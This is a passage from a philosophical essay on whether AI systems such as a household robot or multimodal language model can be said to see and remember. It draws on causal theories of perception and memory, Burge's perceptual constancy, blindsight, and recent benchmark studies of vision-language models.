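It might not have. The language model inside the robot has learned from text where people keep their keys, and a question such as "Are my keys in the drawer?" suggests an answer. If the model produced its note from such clues alone, the keys did not cause the note, just as the clock in Grice's example did not cause the man's impression. Or the picture may have produced the note, but the model's expectations would have produced the same note whatever the picture showed. This would be more like the Censor. Since the model's expectations are in the same network that processes the picture, the censor would be built into the mechanism, and Le Catt thought there was no clear verdict on that version.

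### Describing pictures that are not there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how multimodal models answer questions about pictures they have not been given. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, ranging from chest X-rays to crowds, and sent them without pictures to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of these. On average, the models described visual details on more than 60 per cent of the questions without expressing doubt or mentioning that the picture was missing. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

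The team also gave six standard tests of visual understanding to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without the pictures. Without the pictures, the models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy. This figure is not corrected for guessing, and one of the tests consists of yes-or-no questions, which random guessing would get right about half the time.

In another experiment, they trained a small text-only model, which cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test. On questions from the same test that were not in its training data, it outscored all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average, which luck cannot explain. A high score on that test is evidently poor evidence that a system can read X-rays.

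When the team told GPT-5.1 that the picture had been removed and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests they tried. They infer that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it proceeds as if it had a picture, but not when it is openly guessing. That is possible, but they did not examine the model's internal workings, and being told to guess may have changed its approach in other ways.

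*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces the invented descriptions to ordinary training. The training data never include questions whose picture is missing, so the model gets no practice in noticing when a picture is missing. When the text of a question largely gives away the answer, a model that ignores the picture also does almost as well in training as one that uses it.

Despite this evidence, the models' answers may still depend on a picture when there is one. People have visual experiences in dreams, with their eyes shut, and we don't conclude that they see nothing when their eyes are open. Asadi and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that models never use images.

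Their own results contain good evidence that models do use the pictures. The team removed from three of the tests every question that GPT-5.1 or either of two other models had answered correctly without the picture, so GPT-5.1 had got all the remaining questions wrong without pictures. With the pictures, it got 67.1 per cent of the remaining questions right on a test of academic subjects. If it had been ignoring the pictures, it would mostly have repeated its mistakes. On the remaining questions about microscope images, it got only 15.4 per cent right, so the pictures helped it much less there.

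At least one newer model also invents content for missing inputs less often than earlier models did. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of 500 prompts that referred to absent attachments or contained unfilled blanks. The model avoided inventing the missing content 93.8 per cent of the time, compared with 80.8 per cent for the best earlier Claude model. But a model could learn to point out that a picture is missing without getting better at using the pictures it receives.

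### Changing the picture

A more direct test is to keep the question the same, change the part of the picture that settles the answer, and check whether the model's answer changes to match. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 687 pairs of pictures and 24 models. Some edits changed the number of objects. Others changed a colour or a printed number, moved something, or altered a rule, for example by turning a mirror in a diagram of a laser beam. Each model received the two pictures separately, so it could not compare them.

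The team measured how often a model answered correctly for both pictures in a pair. Among the pairs where it got at least one right, they also measured how often it gave the same answer to both. These measures correspond quite closely to Lewis's two requirements, that experiences match their scenes and that different scenes cause different experiences.

| Model | Both answers right | Same answer to both (of pairs with at least one right) |
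|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 50.6% |

GPT-4o, from 2024, often gave the same answer when the picture had changed, while the best models of 2026 seldom did. Both measures are needed because a model's answers can change with the picture and still be wrong. Kimi K2.6's answers nearly always changed, but it was right about both pictures less than half the time.

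A model might also change its answer because it is erratic. To check, the team edited irrelevant parts of the pictures when testing five of the models. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96 per cent of the relevant edits and only 2 per cent of the irrelevant ones, as we would expect if it could see the relevant detail. For GPT-5-mini the figures were 81 and 40 per cent, so many of its changes were probably due to instability.

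For some models, the dependence was weaker once they had given an answer. When Qwen3.6-Plus received both pictures in the same conversation, it stuck to its first answer 39.2 per cent of the time. The roughly comparable figure for separate conversations was 6.8 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was hardly affected.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, found a similar effect in 15 models whose weights are publicly available. They let a model reason about a picture, then replaced the picture with a similar one that had a different answer and added a remark about checking the image again to the model's own reasoning. The largest model got 88.8 per cent of the new pictures right when it started afresh, but 34.1 per cent when it continued from this remark. When the request to look again came from the user instead, it got 85.4 per cent right. So the model could tell the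 pictures apart, but mostly failed to do so while continuing its own reasoning. This is a little like the prosthetic eye with the loose wire, which gives sight only while the wire is touching.

A model's expectations can also interfere. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, altered pictures to contradict what is usual, for example by changing the number of wings on a bird. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3 per cent on the original pictures to 46.7 per cent on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7 to 46.6 per cent. More of the errors on the altered pictures were the usual answer. The prompts drew attention to what is usual, which made the test harder, and both models are now old.

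Other experiments show that an answer can depend on the picture without depending on the right part of it. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) replaced an object in a photograph with something unrelated and asked whether the original object was there. Six open models answered yes in 27 to 63 per cent of cases. The models did little better than chance without a picture, so they were not just guessing from the question. They were probably inferring the object from the rest of the scene. Testing a model without the picture can therefore mislead in both directions. A model may do well without a picture that it would have used, or do badly without one even though its answers never depended much on the object.

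The subject matter makes a difference too. When Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, replaced the original picture with a very similar one, four small models lost 48 to 61 percentage points of accuracy on general tests but at most 6.5 on medical ones. This may be partly because the models were less accurate on the medical tests to begin with. In a related experiment, one of them got only 56.5 per cent of medical questions right even with the real pictures.

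Researchers can also intervene partway through the process, which is where Le Catt thought we should look in the case of the Censor. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) describes replacing one picture's internal representation with another's at a chosen layer of the network while leaving the text unchanged. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes doing this after the model has begun its answer, with a control in which the new picture differs only in an irrelevant detail. If the answer changes to match the new picture, the later stages depend on the earlier ones. In principle, this could distinguish a model that ignores a picture from one that uses it but would have given the same answer from its expectations alone.

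The newest models discriminate much more finely on some tasks than on others. *MarrBench* (2026) requires models to trace outlines and mark regions, whose locations can hardly be guessed from the wording of a question. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol all traced the 11 glands in a microscope image. On a picture of a circuit board, Gemini marked two defects, while the other two models missed the fainter one. Results were much worse in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks require actively scanning a picture. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 problems at its highest effort setting, while three human participants averaged 96.1 per cent. At its lowest setting, GPT-5.5 solved two problems with the pictures and two without.

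Keys in an open drawer are an easier case than most of these, and a robot running on a recent model might well pass Lewis's test with them. The robot's owner can check by hanging the keys on the hook, starting a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence the new one, and asking where the keys are without mentioning the drawer.

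## The difference between sensing and perceiving

A photographer's light meter also depends on the scene in front of it. Its reading matches the scene's brightness, and scenes of different brightness get different readings. This is roughly what Lewis required of visual experience. Lewis could still deny that the meter sees, since it has no visual experience. But if we set experience aside, as we did to test the robot's camera, we need some other reason to say that the robot sees and the meter doesn't.

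Crudeness may not be the reason a light meter doesn't perceive. A camera's sensor amounts to a grid of millions of tiny light meters, yet a security camera running in an empty warehouse doesn't obviously see the warehouse. Requiring that a perceiver be able to get things wrong may not rule out the meter either, since we can say that the meter gets things wrong when its battery is low.

### Burge's conditions

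The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Origins of Objectivity* associates Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan with the view that a sensory state is mistaken when it fails to help an organism do what it needs to do. By this standard, the meter can't be mistaken because it has no needs, but a plant that turns towards the light can. Tyler Burge, who wrote *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), objected that a state can be wrong and still be useful. An animal's predator detectors might go off too often, and the extra exercise might make the animal stronger and more agile, so that the false alarms helped it to survive.

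Burge described perception as "objective sensory representation by the individual". Taylor (2019), in *Fuzziness in the Mind*, finds three conditions in this phrase:

1. The state is sensory, meaning that it uses information from the sense organs.
2. It is objective, meaning that it involves representing a thing or property in the environment as the same even when its effect on the senses is very different. Psychologists call this capacity perceptual constancy.
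3. It belongs to the whole individual and not just to some part of it.

Burge (2010) gives examples of constancy in *A Real Science of Mind*, a newspaper article. We can see a stone as the same size from six inches and from sixty yards, although its image on the retina is much smaller at sixty yards. A bee can see a surface as yellow in white light and in red light. Plants and bacteria also respond to light, but the light's properties and where it strikes them are enough to explain their responses, so saying that a plant is right or wrong about something adds nothing to the explanation.

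Suppose the robot's owner asks it to bring her yellow mug. For simplicity, assume that its camera measures light in three bands, red, green and blue, and that each measurement is the strength of the light multiplied by the share the surface reflects. Daylight has a strength of 100 in every band, while the kitchen lamp has 100 in red, 60 in green and 20 in blue. The yellow mug reflects 80 per cent of red light, 70 per cent of green and 10 per cent of blue. An orange mug reflects 80, 42 and 2 per cent, and a sheet of white paper reflects 90 per cent in every band.

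| What the camera measures | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow mug in daylight | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| White paper in daylight | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Yellow mug under the lamp | 80 | 42 | 2 |
| White paper under the lamp | 90 | 54 | 18 |
| Orange mug in daylight | 80 | 42 | 2 |

The yellow mug under the lamp has exactly the same effect on the camera as the orange mug in daylight. A device that used only the light from the mug could not tell them apart, however precise it was. But the robot can compare the mug with the paper. In daylight, the yellow mug's measurements divided by the paper's are 0.89, 0.78 and 0.11. Under the lamp they are 80/90, 42/54 and 2/18, which are the same ratios. For the orange mug in daylight they are 0.89, 0.47 and 0.02. A robot that uses these ratios can therefore bring the right mug in either light.

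The robot can also make a new kind of mistake. Suppose the orange mug is standing in daylight next to orange paper that reflects 90, 54 and 18 per cent. The ratios are now those of the yellow mug, so a robot that takes the paper to be white will bring the wrong mug. Its camera has measured the light accurately, but the robot is wrong about the mug. Burge's second condition requires this separation between how a thing is and how it affects the sensor. The light meter registers only the effect on its sensor, so it cannot be wrong about the mug.

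People may do something similar to comparing the mug with the paper. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026) cites evidence that people judge surface colours quite consistently under different lights but are poor at judging the light itself. So constancy may not require working out what the light is.

Burge held that constancies are certainly sufficient for perception and conjectured that they are also necessary. The Notre Dame reviewer thought Burge relied too heavily on vision and neglected what is distinctive about the other senses. Cameras also pose a difficulty for the claim that constancies are sufficient. Many correct automatically for the colour of the light, so that photographs taken indoors don't come out orange, but few people would say they perceive colours.

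The third condition may exclude both the camera and the robot. Burge writes that individuals see and brains don't, which is close to what Bennett and Hacker said, but his reason is that perception helps to explain what a whole animal does, such as eating or finding its way. The camera does nothing with its corrected colours, whereas the robot uses them to choose a mug and carry it to its owner. That gives the robot a better claim to perceive, although Burge was writing about animals and it isn't clear whether doing tasks for somebody else is enough.

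### Constancy and illusion in vision models

Recognising a mug or a set of keys is a weak test of constancy, because a system might do it from a telltale outline alone. Burge thought that representing things as pianos or teacups takes capacities beyond the perceptual system proper, which deals with properties such as shape and colour. So although multimodal models are often good at naming objects, the relevant tests are about these simpler properties.

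Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 models on 236 constancy tasks, most of which used photographs or videos. The average score was 72 per cent for shape, 59 per cent for colour and 58 per cent for size. The best models, including GPT-4o, scored above 90 per cent overall. The researchers left open whether the models can allow for changes in viewing conditions or have only learned from many examples what things are usually like. For example, a round plate seen from the side makes an oval image, but a model that has learned that plates are round can call it round without working out its shape.

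Expectations of this kind are less help in Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia's *AppCon-Bench* (2026), which uses computer-generated objects in 135 materials, many of them differing only in how rough or metallic they are. In the simplest task, the viewer sees one object and has to say which of two others has the same material. Either the lighting or the shape differs between the first object and the other two. The team tested 12 open models and recruited 420 people for the study as a whole. The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, did nearly as well as people on this task:

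| Correct answers | Overall | Lighting changed | Shape changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.2% | 77.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.0% | 79.9% | 74.1% |

An older model, LLaVA-1.6, got 49.9 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Qwen's result is good evidence that a model can track a material under changed lighting about as well as people can. Burge can hardly require more than that, since nobody denies that people perceive materials. But he was concerned with the states behind the answers, and Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues note that answers alone cannot reveal how a model represents a property internally. A probe trained to identify the material from the model's internal state under one light could help. If the probe still worked under another light, and if altering that state changed the model's answer, the model would probably meet Burge's second condition for that property.

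The results for colour are more mixed. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (Yue, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often got coarse comparisons right but were weak on some fine colour differences. On pictures of a standard colour chart, their estimates of colour temperature (how warm or cool the light is) were off by 715 to 1,056 kelvins on average. These poor estimates aren't evidence that the models lack constancy, since people are bad at judging the light too, but the models' weakness on fine differences might be.

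Illusions are another source of evidence, because the processes that produce constancy can also mislead. In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares on a chequerboard are the same grey, but the one in shadow looks lighter. A common explanation is that our visual system allows for the shadow. A device that only measured the light would give the same reading for both squares.

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on new drawings of 25 illusions. Each illusion also had a version with the misleading elements reversed and a control version without them. Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 per cent of the time when asked about the physical facts, but the illusory answers returned when it was asked how the picture looked, even if the prompt had just stated the truth. When Sonnet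 had extended thinking on and picked one side in reply to such a prompt, it picked the illusory side 85 per cent of the time overall and every time on the checker shadow.

Reversing the misleading elements usually reverses the illusion, so a model that only repeated a familiar answer such as "the top line" would have given answers that didn't match the reversed illusions. But both models also reported illusions in some of the control drawings. They nearly always found a triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure that doesn't produce one for people, presumably because they recognised the figure. Their correct answers about the physical facts are also ambiguous, because the things compared in the illusion drawings were always equal, and a model could say so just by recognising a trick. Watanabe concludes that the models may be affected by illusions much as people are, or may have learned how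 people describe them, and that it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

### Blindsight

None of Burge's three conditions mentions consciousness. Someone might grant that a robot has constancies but deny that it sees anything, because it has no visual experience. In Burge and Muñoz-Suárez (2014), *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*, Burge says that a fire engine could look red to two people whose experiences differ in quality. Both perceive it as red because of the pattern of causal relations between them and red things.

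Whether people can see without any experience is partly an empirical question, and the best-known evidence comes from blindsight. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) describes a patient, GY, who lost most of the primary visual cortex on one side of his brain after a traffic accident at age eight. "I've lost all the vision to my right," he said, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet when experimenters made him choose which of two directions something on that side had moved in, he was right nearly every time in some conditions. Most researchers conclude that people like GY can visually distinguish things without being aware of them.

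Phillips argues that GY has very poor conscious vision and is cautious about reporting it. Suppose a circle flashes during one of two short intervals and leaves a faint impression. If somebody asks GY after each interval whether he saw anything, he may say no both times because the impression was too weak to be worth mentioning. If he has to say which interval contained the circle, he can choose the one with the stronger impression and be right. Michel and Lau reply that this account explains some studies but may not fit several key findings taken together.

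Taylor asks instead whether patients with blindsight meet Burge's conditions. One of them, TN, walked unprompted along a corridor full of obstacles, which looks like something a whole person does by sight. But another patient, DB, lacked even the basic processing that colour constancy requires. Taylor thinks perception is a natural kind with a cluster of typical features, and that when only some are present, as in blindsight, there may be no fact about whether the person perceives.

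In people with undamaged brains, constancy can apparently occur without awareness. When a ring appears just after a coloured disc and keeps people from noticing the disc, they name the ring's colour faster if it matches the disc's surface colour than if it matches the wavelength of the light coming from the disc. Phillips doesn't dispute the constancy, but he doubts that people perceive the disc, since the disc may only speed up processing in some part of the visual system.

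All these cases fall well short of ordinary sight, so Ned Block imagined one that comes closer. A super-blindsighter has learned to prompt himself. Without being asked, he just knows that there is an X in his blind field, much as some people just know what time it is. He can reason from this knowledge and act on it, but he says he has no visual experience of the X. Block thinks we can believe him.

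If we say that the super-blindsighter knows about the X but doesn't see it, we seem to be treating experience as a criterion for seeing. But Dennett suspected that we were influenced by how little the super-blindsighter knows about the X. He asked us to imagine a patient who could tell at a glance that there was a bright orange italic X, two inches high, with a grey smudge on one arm, on a blue-green background. Dennett would not have believed this patient if he denied having any visual experience. This example is a good reason to distrust the verdict on Block's case, but it will not persuade somebody who is sure that Dennett's patient could be telling the truth.

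If seeing requires experience, no test of constancy can show that the robot sees, because it could pass them all without being conscious. Its owner could still rely on an unconscious robot to find her keys, as we could rely on a super-blindsighter, but "it saw them" would be false or at best a figure of speech. If seeing can be unconscious, the tests are directly relevant to whether the robot sees, and there would be a good case that a robot sees if it used its constancies to move around and fetch things.

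Phillips's account of blindsight doesn't settle which of these is right. Even if every human who discriminates things by sight is conscious of them, a machine might do it differently. But his account does remove the most famous apparent example of sight without experience. In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021), Phillips argues that we should assume perception is conscious until somebody shows otherwise.

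### Systems that take in only text

A language model without a camera doesn't even have the beginnings of sight, and some people conclude that it cannot think either. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, puts their argument like this:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

The second premise has a long history. Aquinas and Hume both traced our ideas back to the senses. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave a modern version in 1990, when he asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything. On his view, a system's symbol for red has meaning only if it has the right causal connection to seeing red things.

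Chalmers attacks the second premise by extending a thought experiment from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. Avicenna described a man created fully formed and floating in space, with his vision covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. He was sure that this man would affirm his own existence while perceiving nothing. The floating man still has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", which has never had senses or even mental imagery. It might start by judging that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers argues that since we can conceive of such a thinker, it is possible unless we find something that rules it out, such as a discovery that all thinking depends on a hidden process involving the senses. He knows of no good evidence for that, particularly for mathematical thinking.

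A critic could say that the description simply stipulates that the pure thinker thinks. Avicenna's man is persuasive because he is an adult human, and as far as we know, adults can think only because they grew up with senses. Chalmers accepts that a human born without senses would very probably never learn to think. But the second premise is supposed to hold for every possible thinker, and a fact about human development doesn't establish that. The critic needs to explain why arithmetic in particular would be impossible without senses.

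Chalmers claims only that this argument fails to show that language models don't think. He accepts that a pure thinker could have thoughts about numbers, causes and itself, but could not fully grasp what red is. It probably could not think about Barack Obama or water either, because it would have no connection with them. Being able to take in and produce text would help a good deal. People who have met Obama write about him, and a thinker that reads what they write is connected to him through them, as we are connected to Julius Caesar. Its grasp of red would still be incomplete. Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Engineering Sentience* that when a language model correctly says red is more like pink than blue, its knowledge, if it is knowledge at all, is of how colours look to other people.

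The first premise is also open to question, since receiving text might count as sensing. Chalmers finds three elements in the idea of sensing: input from outside, a rich kind of experience, and representation in an analogue or picture-like format. Receiving text counts as sensing if outside input is enough, but probably not if the experience or the format is required.

Even if text is a sense, it doesn't follow that a model perceives the things it reads about. When the owner types "my keys are in the hall drawer", the model's answers come to depend on where the keys are, because she would have typed something else if they had been on the hook. But we would ordinarily say that she told the model where they were, not that it saw them. It is also unclear whether the model perceives her words in Burge's sense. Someone who reads handwriting has to recognise the same letter in many different shapes.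 Software turns typed letters into tokens before they reach the model, and a given word nearly always produces the same tokens, so there is hardly any variation for a perceptual constancy to overcome.

Now suppose somebody types in the colour of every pixel in a photograph of the hall as a long list of numbers. Chalmers expects that a powerful enough text-only model could handle the list about as well as a multimodal model handles the picture, and he is tentatively inclined to count this as a sort of sensing. If the text-only model could use such lists to find the keys under changing light, it would be odd to say it lacked the multimodal model's constancy just because the numbers came in as text.

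## What remembering requires

When the robot's owner asks about the keys at three, they are no longer in front of its camera. Even if it saw them at 9:04, she now wants it to remember. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) distinguishes several things this could mean. Remembering how to ride a bicycle is procedural memory. Remembering that Budapest is the capital of Hungary is semantic memory, or memory of facts. Remembering giving a talk in Budapest is episodic memory, or memory of a particular event that one experienced. Subject matter alone doesn't separate the last two. A man who remembers that he visited the CN Tower as a child, but only because his parents later told him so, has a semantic memory of the visit and no episodic memory of it. The philosophical debate is mostly about episodic memory.

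### Martin and Deutscher's conditions

The most influential answer comes from C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher's paper *Remembering* (1966). As Deutscher later wrote in *Remembering "Remembering"*, they set out to "define what it is to remember". Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote the three conditions they arrived at. Someone remembers a past thing only if:

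1. he represents it, within certain limits of accuracy;
2. he observed it at the time (or, if it was something private such as an itch, it was his); and
3. his experience of it was operative in producing a state, or a series of states, in him that was finally operative in producing his present representation.

Representing a past event doesn't require words or mental images. A painter can do it with a picture, and a swimmer might do it by repeating the same movements. Langland-Hassan remarks in *Propping up the Causal Theory* that he cannot remember the Battle of Waterloo. He fails the second condition because he wasn't there.

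To see the point of the third condition, suppose that Joan's family had a picnic by a lake on each of her childhood birthdays. She is now seventy, and a stroke has damaged her memory. When people ask about her past, she sincerely tells them stories that her brain puts together almost at random. Her niece asks about her ninth birthday, and Joan says that it rained, that her brother was sick in the car and that her aunt brought a trifle. By luck, this is all true, although her brain has kept no trace of that day.

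Joan was there and her account is accurate, so she meets the first two conditions. But she is making the story up, and her experience at nine played no part in producing it, so she fails the third. Lewis describes a parallel case for perception, in which a man hallucinates a wizard while a wizard happens to be standing in front of him.

In Martin and Deutscher's sense, a cause can be operative even if something else would have produced the same result without it. Suppose a healthy Joan really remembers the rain, while her brother sits beside her, ready to remind her if she hesitates. She would have said that it rained even without that memory, but what she retained is in fact what made her say so. The same reasoning applied to sight favours Le Catt's verdict that the woman in the Censor case does see.

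None of the conditions requires people to recognise their memories as memories. Martin and Deutscher describe a painter who believes he is painting an imaginary scene but produces a detailed picture of one from his childhood. Andonovski's *Causation in Memory* quotes their verdict that "the only reasonable explanation" is that he is remembering. If they are right, a person can remember something without believing that they are remembering it. They treat the match between the picture and the scene as a sign that the childhood experience shaped the picture, since so many details would hardly agree by chance. But a match doesn't prove that someone is remembering, because Joan's details agree too and she isn't remembering.

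### Prompting and relearning

An experience can also cause someone to describe it later without remembering it. In another of Martin and Deutscher's cases, Kent has an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident erases his memory of the first. Gray then tells him the whole story, and in time Kent forgets that he heard it from Gray and believes he remembers the accident. Kent seems to meet all three conditions. He was in the accident, he can describe it accurately, and his experience helped to cause his description, since otherwise he would have had nothing to tell Gray. But as Langland-Hassan says, he has relearned about the accident, much as a stranger could have learned about it from Gray.

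Martin and Deutscher therefore added a clause about prompting, which requires the past experience to have produced a state in the person that is operative "in the circumstances in which he is prompted". A prompt is anything that sets off or assists a memory, such as a question, a photograph or a friend's story. When Gray tells Kent the story, Kent retains nothing from the accident, so no such state can be operative.

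The clause allows for help. Sutton and Windhorst quote an elderly couple trying to name a show they saw on their honeymoon about fifty years earlier. One of them recalls that John Hanson was in it, and the other at once says "Desert Song". Hanson's name prompted the title but didn't supply it, so the title presumably came from something the second speaker had retained.

Michaelian and Robins explain in *Beyond the causal theory?* that Martin and Deutscher judged whether a prompted person is remembering by the role the prompt's information plays, rather than by how much information it supplies. Deutscher later described a version of Kent's case in which the accident begins to come back to Kent as he repeats what Gray has told him. Even if Gray supplied every detail, Kent is remembering if a state left by the accident is now helping to produce his account. If Kent also mentions a smell of petrol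 that Gray left out, that is good evidence of such a state. An extra detail isn't required, though, because the state might hold only the details Gray mentioned.

### The palm and the metal box

Martin and Deutscher considered a simpler rule that would exclude Kent. It requires the causal chain from the experience to the present representation to run without interruption inside the person's body, and Kent's chain passes through Gray. They rejected the rule because of two further cases, both of which Sutton and Windhorst quote.

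In one imagined case, a student who cannot remember the formulae in a chemistry book burns them into his palm with a hot needle. In the examination he feels the marks and writes the formulae correctly. The causal chain has never left his body, but Martin and Deutscher say that he remembers only what he inscribed on his palm, not what he read in the book. So the rule that the chain must stay inside the body is too permissive. Like Gray's story for Kent, the marks are a prompt, and the student can report no more than they supply.

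The other case shows that the rule also excludes too much. Martin and Deutscher imagine creatures who can represent the past as efficiently as we can, in the various ways we do, but who carry metal boxes around. Each creature receives a factory-made box at birth and then gradually develops the ability to remember. Without its box, it can remember nothing, however recent. The creatures "do not ask the box questions about the past", but when connected to it, "they remember as we do".

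This case matters most for machines. If Martin and Deutscher are right about the creatures, a system might still remember even if its memories were in a manufactured part outside its body that somebody could unplug. Lewis took a similar view of sight, allowing that a prosthetic eye's computer might be in another room. The robot's owner therefore cannot conclude that the robot doesn't remember just because its memories are stored in a data centre.

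The palm and the box both hold records outside the brain, yet only the creatures remember. The difference is in how they use the records. The student has to feel the marks and read them, as he would read a crib sheet. A creature doesn't inspect its box at all. When somebody asks it about yesterday, the box is part of what responds to the question, as our brains are. Practice could blur this distinction. If the student used his marks for years, until the formulae simply came to him whenever his palm touched the desk, it would be harder to say that he was only reading them. (The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that someone could remember by means of a notebook in much this way.)

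Because Martin and Deutscher stipulate that the creatures remember as we do, the case shows only that a memory mechanism's location and maker don't matter when everything else is the same. A system that used its past very differently from us might fail to remember for some other reason. Robert Rupert objected to Clark that psychologists have found highly specific characteristics in human memory, which a person with a notebook is unlikely to share. Martin and Deutscher would probably not have been persuaded, since they refused to identify remembering with whatever "fits the facts in our world". Whether they were right depends on whether "remember" refers to what memory does or to the particular process that does it in us.

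### Memory traces

If it doesn't matter whether the chain stays inside the body, something else has to distinguish the creatures from the student and from Kent. Martin and Deutscher proposed the memory trace, a lasting state that an experience produces and that the person later uses to represent that experience. They called the trace "an indispensable part of our idea of memory".

A lasting effect of an experience is a trace of it only if the effect holds information about the experience. Michaelian and Robins describe Roger, who is hypnotised at a magic show. From then on, other people can put him into a highly suggestible state. His friend Lane does so and tells him about the show, and Roger accepts every word. The show left Roger with a state that plays a part when Lane prompts him, so he satisfies the clause about prompting. But his suggestibility holds no information about the show,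 since he would presumably have accepted a story about a circus just as readily.

To exclude such cases, Martin and Deutscher required the state to be "a structural analogue of the thing remembered", to the extent that the person can accurately represent it. They mentioned the usual comparisons to a coin's imprint in wax and the grooves of a gramophone record. A groove varies with the music without resembling it. As Sutton and Windhorst explain, a trace needs only as many features as there are details that the person can relate. If a healthy Joan can report the rain, her brother's sickness and the trifle, her trace must have at least three features. Those features don't need to resemble what she reports, and the trace may have lost the rest of the day.

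Even so, most philosophers of memory have dropped this requirement. Langland-Hassan reports that they leave the form of traces for scientists to discover and require only that there be a trace of some kind. Other philosophers objected to requiring traces at all. According to Michaelian and Robins, one worried that putting them into the definition would "dictate to science what to discover in the human brain". Norman Malcolm worried, conversely, that Martin and Deutscher were importing a scientific notion into an everyday concept.

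Malcolm has a point, because a child can understand "You don't remember that, we told you about it" without any theory of the brain. But the child must grasp that remembering an event involves having kept something of it, and a trace in the modest sense is hardly more than that. Plausibly, "remember" partly means retaining something from the event and drawing on it now, while the structural analogue looks more like a hypothesis about how people remember.

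### Blended memories

Brains may store many memories in the same connections rather than keep a separate trace for each event. On this distributed view, each experience changes the strengths of many connections in a network, and later experiences change many of them again, much as training repeatedly adjusts a language model's weights. John Sutton writes that memories "are blended, not laid down independently once and for all". Langland-Hassan compares the older view of traces to a library of recordings and the newer one to a theatre's stock of props, where one kitchen set serves for every kitchen scene. He notes that scientists are still divided.

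Suppose that a healthy Joan has blended her childhood birthdays in this way, and says it rained on her ninth. Her experience that day helped shape the connections that produce her answer, but so did every other wet birthday. They all meet the causal condition equally, so it doesn't determine which one she is remembering. Langland-Hassan wants to keep a causal theory, but he thinks that if one trace can serve for several events, the theory needs a further condition, such as one about the person's intentions.

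Some of what Joan retains may still come from a single day. If her hat blew into the lake only on her ninth birthday, and she mentions it, then barring a lucky guess her story depends on what happened that day, and would have been different had the hat stayed on. The rain in her story doesn't depend on that day in the same way. A causal theorist could therefore take the details one at a time, and say that Joan remembers losing her hat but is only filling in the rain.

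People fill in much of what they remember. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, discusses experiments in which people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "tired" and "dream", and later remember a word that fits the theme but wasn't on the list, such as "sleep". They have evidently retained the theme and supplied a likely word. Sutton and Windhorst think that accurate memories are constructed as much as false ones, which is a problem for Martin and Deutscher's definition of remembering. Suppose a woman sees a car crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. Someone tells her that the car was green, and she comes to remember it as green. Sutton and Windhorst say that she isn't remembering under Martin and Deutscher's conditions, although she is now more accurate than when her memory had the right causal history. They find this odd, and suggest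 that the definition might have to give up either accuracy or the continuous causal chain.

It is less odd if we take the details one at a time. The witness remembers the crash but has learned the colour of the car rather than remembering it. Other people often correct our beliefs about the past, and we don't normally think their corrections become our memories. This answer implies that people don't, strictly speaking, remember much of what they sincerely say they remember. Martin and Deutscher's "limits of accuracy" won't change this, because the problem is where the details came from, not whether they are right.

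### Remembering without realising it

Debus (2010), in *Accounting for Epistemic Relevance*, raised another challenge by arguing that a causal connection is not enough for memory. As Michaelian and Robins explain her view, the person must also be disposed to take the memory into account when judging what happened, typically by believing that the remembered event occurred. The painter has no such disposition, so on her view he has only an apparent memory.

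Suppose the painter's scene is a farm with a red gate, and somebody asks him whether the farm where he grew up had a gate like that. He says he has no idea. It would be strange to tell him that he remembers it perfectly well. But his sister, seeing the picture, could naturally say that he was painting the old farm from memory without realising it. She is explaining where the picture came from, whereas the person who asked about the gate wanted information from the painter, who couldn't provide it.

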